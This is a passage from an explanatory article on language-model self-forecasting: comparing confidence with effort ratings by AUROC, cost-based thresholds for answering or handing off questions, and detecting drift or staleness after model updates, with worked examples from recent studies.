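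For each model, the researchers compared the AUROC of its best rating with the AUROC of its confidence. On standard tasks, the average gain was 10.1 percentage points for commercial models and 8.4 for open ones. On hard tasks, it was 6.7 points for commercial models and 8.9 for open ones. Effort and ability were usually the best ratings, while pleasantness, goals and self-esteem added little.

One likely reason is that many confidence ratings are tied, which pulls AUROC towards 0.5. Models reported maximum confidence in 37% of cases but minimum effort in only 6%.

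The paper also reports better calibration for effort, but this is weaker evidence than effort's better resolution. The researchers rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1 and treated it as a probability, although an effort rating of 3 out of 10 was never meant as a 70% or 80% chance of success. For GPT-5.2 mini on hard tasks, calibration error was 0.088 for effort and 0.150 for confidence, and resolution was 0.070 for effort and 0.043 for confidence. Recalibration could remove most of both calibration errors.

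#### Does choosing the best rating afterwards inflate the gain?

The highest of seven noisy estimates tends to be too high. Confidence is one of the seven, so the gain can never be negative. With about 3,200 answers per model at each difficulty level, the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.01. If all seven ratings were equally good and their errors independent, the best would beat confidence by about 1.4 points through luck. That is too little to explain gains of 7 to 10 points. But luck could add about 4 points in a single domain, which has about 400 answers.

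A second set of results, which combines the answers of all 12 models, separates a fixed choice from one made afterwards:

| Kind of task | Confidence | Effort | Best rating, chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.856 (ability) |
| Procedural knowledge | 0.681 | 0.769 | 0.769 (effort) |
| Quick, intuitive judgement | 0.697 | 0.665 | 0.718 (ability) |
| Slow, deliberate reasoning | 0.638 | 0.722 | 0.722 (effort) |
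| **Average of 17 overlapping groups** | **0.664** | **0.682** | **0.710** |

Choosing the best rating for each kind of task gains 4.6 points over confidence, while using the effort rating for every task gains 1.8. The pattern makes sense because reasoning takes effort, while a model can recall a wrong fact as easily as a right one. A fair test would be to choose the rating for each kind of task using half of the tasks and measure the gain on the other half.

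#### Differences between tasks

These AUROCs also combine tasks of very different difficulty, as in the two-domain example. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested better ways of asking for confidence, they used a small set of tasks with average accuracies from 4% to 89%. On those tasks, GPT-5.2 mini's ability ratings and a Qwen model's effort ratings both reached an AUROC of 0.89. By a rough calculation, using only each task's average accuracy as the forecast would give about 0.80. GPT-5.2 mini's confidence also reached 0.89 when the model first listed four possible answers, which removed the advantage of its ability ratings.

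Within individual tasks, the ratings separated right from wrong answers less well. On deliberate reasoning, the best rating averaged 0.74 when the researchers combined each model's answers across tasks, but about 0.64 when they analysed each task separately. They chose the best rating separately for every model and task, which inflates the lower figure. On a task with 100 questions, the best of seven random, independent ratings would average about 0.58.

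Effort may therefore work partly as a measure of task difficulty. To check this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rate how hard each question would be for a language model and for a college graduate. On standard tasks, effort and ability still helped predict success for most models after the researchers accounted for these ratings. On hard tasks, with both ratings included, ability still helped predict success for a majority of the 12 models, but effort did for only six.

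The strongest evidence for a self-model in this study comes from combining the ratings with gradient boosting, which learns a series of small decision trees from graded outcomes. Compared with confidence alone, it raised AUROC by 5 points on standard tasks and 11 on hard ones for commercial models, and by 11 and 17 points for open models. A simple average of the ratings did worse than confidence alone. The researchers tested gradient boosting on held-out answers, but the training data could include other answers to the same tasks. The trees may have learned to identify a task from its pattern of ratings and predict its usual success rate, so the gain could be smaller on new task families.

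## Acting on the forecast and keeping it up to date

To act on a forecast, a system needs a rule that turns a probability into a decision, and the rule follows from the costs. Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong one −c and no answer 0. If the forecast is p, answering is worth on average

p − c(1 − p)

which is positive when

p > c / (1 + c)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and abstaining scores 0, the system should answer only when the forecast is above 0.8. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) starts with a chosen threshold t and sets the penalty for a mistake at t/(1 − t) points. The paper proposes stating the threshold in the test's instructions.

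Handing a question to a person usually has some value, h, which raises the threshold for answering to (c + h)/(1 + c). Suppose a lawyer gets the contract question right 98% of the time and charges the equivalent of 0.5. If the penalty for a mistake is 4, handing over the question is worth 0.98 − 0.08 − 0.50 = 0.40, and the threshold becomes 0.88. The assistant's forecasts of 0.84 and 0.86 are both below that, so the lawyer should get the question. If no lawyer were available, either forecast would be high enough for the assistant to answer.

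### What better discrimination is worth

The table applies the rule to the 200 attempts in the two-domain example, where the target model gets 90 of 100 right in domain A and 50 of 100 in domain B:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold | Answer everything | Domain forecast | Recalibrated raw confidence | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.80 | −100 | 50 | 26 | 51 |
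| 9 | 0.90 | −400 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

If each wrong answer loses 4 points, a system using the domain forecast answers all of A, with 90 right and 10 wrong, and scores 90 − 40 = 50. Using raw confidence, it answers every high-confidence question, with 98 right and 18 wrong, and scores 98 − 72 = 26. Using both, it answers only the high-confidence questions in A, with 63 right and 3 wrong, and scores 63 − 12 = 51. Leaving out the low-confidence answers in A gains only one point because 79% of them are right.

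The combination has an AUROC of 0.82 in every row, but it beats the domain forecast by 20 points in the first row, 1 in the second and 36 in the third. A developer should therefore calculate the gain at the costs that will apply in use before paying for a better self-model.

The rule also requires calibrated probabilities. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the threshold is 0.75, so a system that uses the target model's stated 95% and 80% without adjustment answers every question and scores −40. After recalibration, it answers only the high-confidence questions and scores 44.

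In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested the rule on real answers from Qwen3-14B, with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. They trained a correctness model on 8,000 graded answers to TriviaQA questions. Compared with the target model's own recalibrated P(True), the correctness model raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

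On a second question set, NQ-Open, the correctness model again did better than P(True), but it scored lower than declining every question would have. With calibrated forecasts, the rule cannot do worse on average than declining them all, so the forecasts were probably too high on this set. Terven and colleagues had calibrated them only on TriviaQA. Their grading, which accepts only answers that match a listed one, may also have lowered the score.

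### Letting the model decide

A simpler design would tell the model the consequences of each option and let it choose. Barkan, Black and Sourbut studied such choices in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, first asking models to predict their own success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every Llama, GPT and Claude model they tested overestimated its success rate, although most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models generally didn't rank them any better. Overconfidence fell steadily with general ability only in the Claude family.

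In a second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row. A job paid $1 for working code and cost $1 for faulty code. When deciding whether to accept each job, the model also stated its probability of success. It then saw the results of the jobs it had accepted. Every tested model could solve the same half of the tasks, and none could solve the other half. Accepting every job would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

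GPT 4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine offers, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose, although its AUROC did not improve. Declining jobs at random would have left the expected profit at zero. Sonnet must therefore have had some ability from the start to tell which jobs it was more likely to succeed at, and declining more jobs let it profit from that ability.

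Barkan and colleagues also tested whether the decisions were rational given the models' own forecasts. They grouped the offers by how much money the model had when each offer came, and found the forecast threshold that best separated accepted from declined jobs. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all decisions. A threshold also shows how heavily a model weighs losses against gains. For example, a model that accepts only jobs with a forecast above 0.7 weighs a lost dollar 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as heavily as a gained one. All the models were averse to risk, but their forecasts were so high that they still accepted too many bad jobs.

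This is a fairly weak test of rationality because the researchers fitted the thresholds to the same decisions they were explaining. If a model accepts 90% of offers, a threshold of zero already matches 90% of its decisions. Stating the forecast and the decision in one reply also makes the two more likely to agree.

The third experiment followed ten models through 499 software repairs of up to 70 tool calls each, with a new forecast after every call. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Their AUROC rose at first, because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve. It then fell below its starting level as their confidence also grew on tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling successes from failures after finishing than after the first call. Reasoning models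 did no better than the others. A system that stops failing runs should therefore check which step gives the most informative forecasts, as it may not be the latest.

#### When the stakes change

The job offers always had the same stakes, but *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer up to 100, where the right confidence threshold for answering is 0.99. On a set of very hard exam questions, models still answered almost all of them. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

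The two studies are compatible because a model can apply a threshold consistently and still fail to adjust it when the stakes change. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a built-in threshold in Qwen 80B. When given no threshold, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 67.5%.

Wang and colleagues then applied the cost rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence. At penalties of 10 or more, this raised all ten models' scores, but they all stayed below zero, so never answering would have scored higher. The stated confidence was far too high for the rule to work. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, averaged 91% confidence with an expected calibration error of 0.84.

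Training can teach a model to move its threshold. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) put a target accuracy in the prompt and rewarded the model using the matching penalty for mistakes. Earlier attempts had failed, which they attribute to a common training step that divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group. If half the sampled answers are right and half are wrong, the rescaled rewards are +1 and −1 whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 or 9, so the size of the penalty has no effect. Without that step, increasing the target from 10% to 90% raised a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and the accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%, still well below the 90% target.

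### Letting an outside rule decide

In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) compared informing a model about its weaknesses with taking the decision away from it. The benchmark covers 16 models and eight domains, such as arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social understanding. Models forecast poorly on tasks that combined two domains. On 112 such tasks, every model's average confidence was above 73% and its accuracy was below 54%.

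The main experiment used 597 tasks, each with two parts from different domains. A domain counted as weak for a model if the model's accuracy there, measured beforehand, was below its own median across the domains. The confident failure rate is the share of weak-domain parts that the model attempted without help and got wrong:

| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information | 0.600 |
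| Model sees its own calibration scores | 0.605 |
| Scores, plus instructions on how to act on them | 0.514 |
| Outside software enforces the rule | 0.143 |

Showing models their scores made no significant difference, but instructions helped somewhat. In the last condition, software used the scores to send parts in weak domains to a tool or a person. With other definitions of a weak domain, the reduction was 53% to 61% instead of 76%. When Wang counted missing results as failures, the rate fell from 0.706 to 0.349.

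Some of the reduction comes from how the measure works, because a part that the model hands over can never count as a failure. A rule that handed over every weak-domain part would score zero. In figures for 11 of the models, covering strong and weak domains, the rule reduced the share of parts attempted from 90% to 46% and wrong answers from 57% of all parts to 25%. Handing over equally many parts at random would have reduced wrong answers to about 29%, so most of the reduction came from attempting less. The rule did select better work for the models, as their accuracy on the parts they kept rose from 36% to 46%.

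The rule's benefit depends on who takes over. Without handovers, the models got 37% of the parts right. With the rule, the whole system got 47% right if the person or tool taking over was right half the time, and 62% if that person or tool was right 80% of the time. In the paper's cost model, the rule raises costs by only 0.3%, although it hands over about half the parts. A firm that pays lawyers to take over would face a much larger increase. About 39% of the handovers were unnecessary because the model would have succeeded alone.

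A median split always marks about half the domains as weak, even for a model that is right 95% of the time in all of them. If the penalty for a mistake is 4, the models should also have skipped most of the parts they kept. A threshold based on penalties avoids both problems, provided the success rates are up to date.

### What makes the record stale

Several kinds of change can make a log a poor guide to the current system:

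| Change | What may no longer hold | First step |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Success rates, calibration gaps, answer lengths, probes | Rerun a fixed set of logged questions |
| Quantisation (storing the model's weights with fewer bits) | Latency, and sometimes calibration | Rerun a smaller set |
| New prompt or tool | Every cell that uses it | Rerun those cells |
| Different users | The mix of questions | Grade a random sample of recent requests |

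A better model can still fail at tasks its predecessor solved. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates of small open models that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming tasks, the old versions had solved 121 to 296 tasks, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of these. No signal reliably identified such failures across tasks and updates. On MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence had an AUROC for detecting such failures of 0.82 to 0.85 among questions the old version had got right, but only 0.59 to 0.63 among all questions. In deployment, there is usually no way to know which questions the old version would have got right.

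A popular way to reduce retesting is to run a new version only on the problems that the old one failed. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) does this, which cut output tokens by 77% to 89% and almost fully preserved the ranking of models. However, the shortcut overestimates the success rate because it counts every old success as still solved. Suppose the old version solved 800 of 1,000 problems, and the new one solves 100 of the 200 failures but breaks 40 of the 800 successes. The shortcut gives 90%, while the true rate is 86%. Rerunning a random 200 of the old successes as well would reveal about ten of the broken answers, enough to correct the estimate to within about 2.5 points, and would still save 600 runs.

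Quantisation seems to damage probes less than fine-tuning does. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes to detect content such as harmful requests and personal data, then changed the underlying model. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of cases after quantisation and in 43% after a common form of fine-tuning. In a follow-up test, realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 damaged cases without new labels. Duan did not test probes that predict success, and realignment may not be enough for those, because fine-tuning can also change which questions the model gets right.

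Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, gave the same 3,000 trivia questions to a 16-bit and a compressed version of Llama 3 8B. The four subject areas ranked in the same order in both versions by the AUROC of the model's confidence, but their rankings by the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ were unrelated. Four areas would match in order by chance one time in 24, so this is modest support for relying on AUROC after quantisation.

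When the users change, the success rates of individual cells may still be right. If people simply ask more legal questions, reweighting the cells corrects the overall rate. If they start to send longer contracts, the rate for the contract cell is out of date, and new grades are needed to measure the change.

### Testing the options not chosen

The log covers only the strategies a system uses, so the system's rule for choosing a strategy can hide an improvement. Suppose the system hands over all proofs because it forecasts a success rate of 0.30. If a new version raises the true rate to 0.85, the log will contain no proof attempts by that version to correct the forecast.

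The system can solve this by running trials on a random 5% of the proofs it hands over. In each trial, the model also attempts the proof, and the system withholds the result from the user and later grades it against the expert's proof. The trials use compute and grading time but put no user at risk. If the system hands over 200 proofs a week, the trials yield ten attempts. If eight of them succeed, the old forecast of 0.30 is almost certainly wrong, because if it were right, eight or more successes would occur only about once in 600 weeks.

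When two strategies are both safe to use, choosing between them at random lowers accuracy only slightly. If the less favoured one is 2 percentage points less accurate, using it for 5% of requests lowers overall accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

### A simple drift check

A developer can check for drift by comparing the number of recent successes with the number the self-model forecast:

z = Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ) / √Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

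Here pᵢ is the forecast saved at the time and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the forecasts are calibrated and the outcomes independent, z rarely falls outside ±3. For 200 recent contract answers, each with a forecast of 0.84, the expected number of successes is 168, with a standard deviation of 5.2. If only 152 were right, z is −3.1, and the developer should investigate.

With a limit of 3, about 0.3% of checks produce a false alarm, so a system that checks 200 cells every week will get one about every two weeks. The check also misses small changes. With 200 answers, the success rate has to fall by about 10 percentage points before the chance of an alarm reaches 80%. The check won't detect a self-model that has stopped ranking questions correctly but still gets the average right, so the developer should track AUROC as well.

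The graded answers should come from a random sample of requests, not just those that users react to. If AUROC has not fallen, the forecasts still rank answers as well as before, and recalibrating them is usually enough. If it has fallen, the self-model needs retraining.

### Discounting old records

To track gradual change, each record's weight can shrink with age. If the weight is multiplied by 0.9 each week, a record counts for half after about seven weeks. For a cell that gets 20 attempts a week, the weights add up to 200 in the long run. The weighted successes and attempts replace the raw counts in the Beta-binomial formula. With a lower factor, the estimates adapt faster but are noisier.

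A known change, such as a new model version, calls for an immediate discount. The old record can then serve as a prior with a limited weight. If earlier updates changed success rates in such cells by a standard deviation of τ, and the old rate is m, the variance formula used for shrinkage gives a weight of

k = m(1 − m)/τ² − 1

For an old rate of 0.84 and typical changes of 8 percentage points, k is 20, so a log of 500 attempts counts as only 20. If the new version gets 36 of its first 50 questions right, the estimate is (36 + 16.8)/(50 + 20) = 0.75. With the old records at full weight, it would be 0.83, above the 0.8 threshold, and the system would keep answering questions it should decline.

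Some agents instead update themselves by writing lessons from past runs, which can give one chance event far too much weight. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, had 11 models choose between two tools using a log of at least 180 runs of each, which showed which tool was more reliable. After the better tool had failed once by chance, models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when they read a lesson written from that failure and 0.4% of the time when they read an irrelevant note. The effect was clear in six models and small or absent in the other five, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Counting successes and failures avoids the problem, because one more failure after 204 successes in 240 runs lowers the success rate by only 0.4 percentage points.
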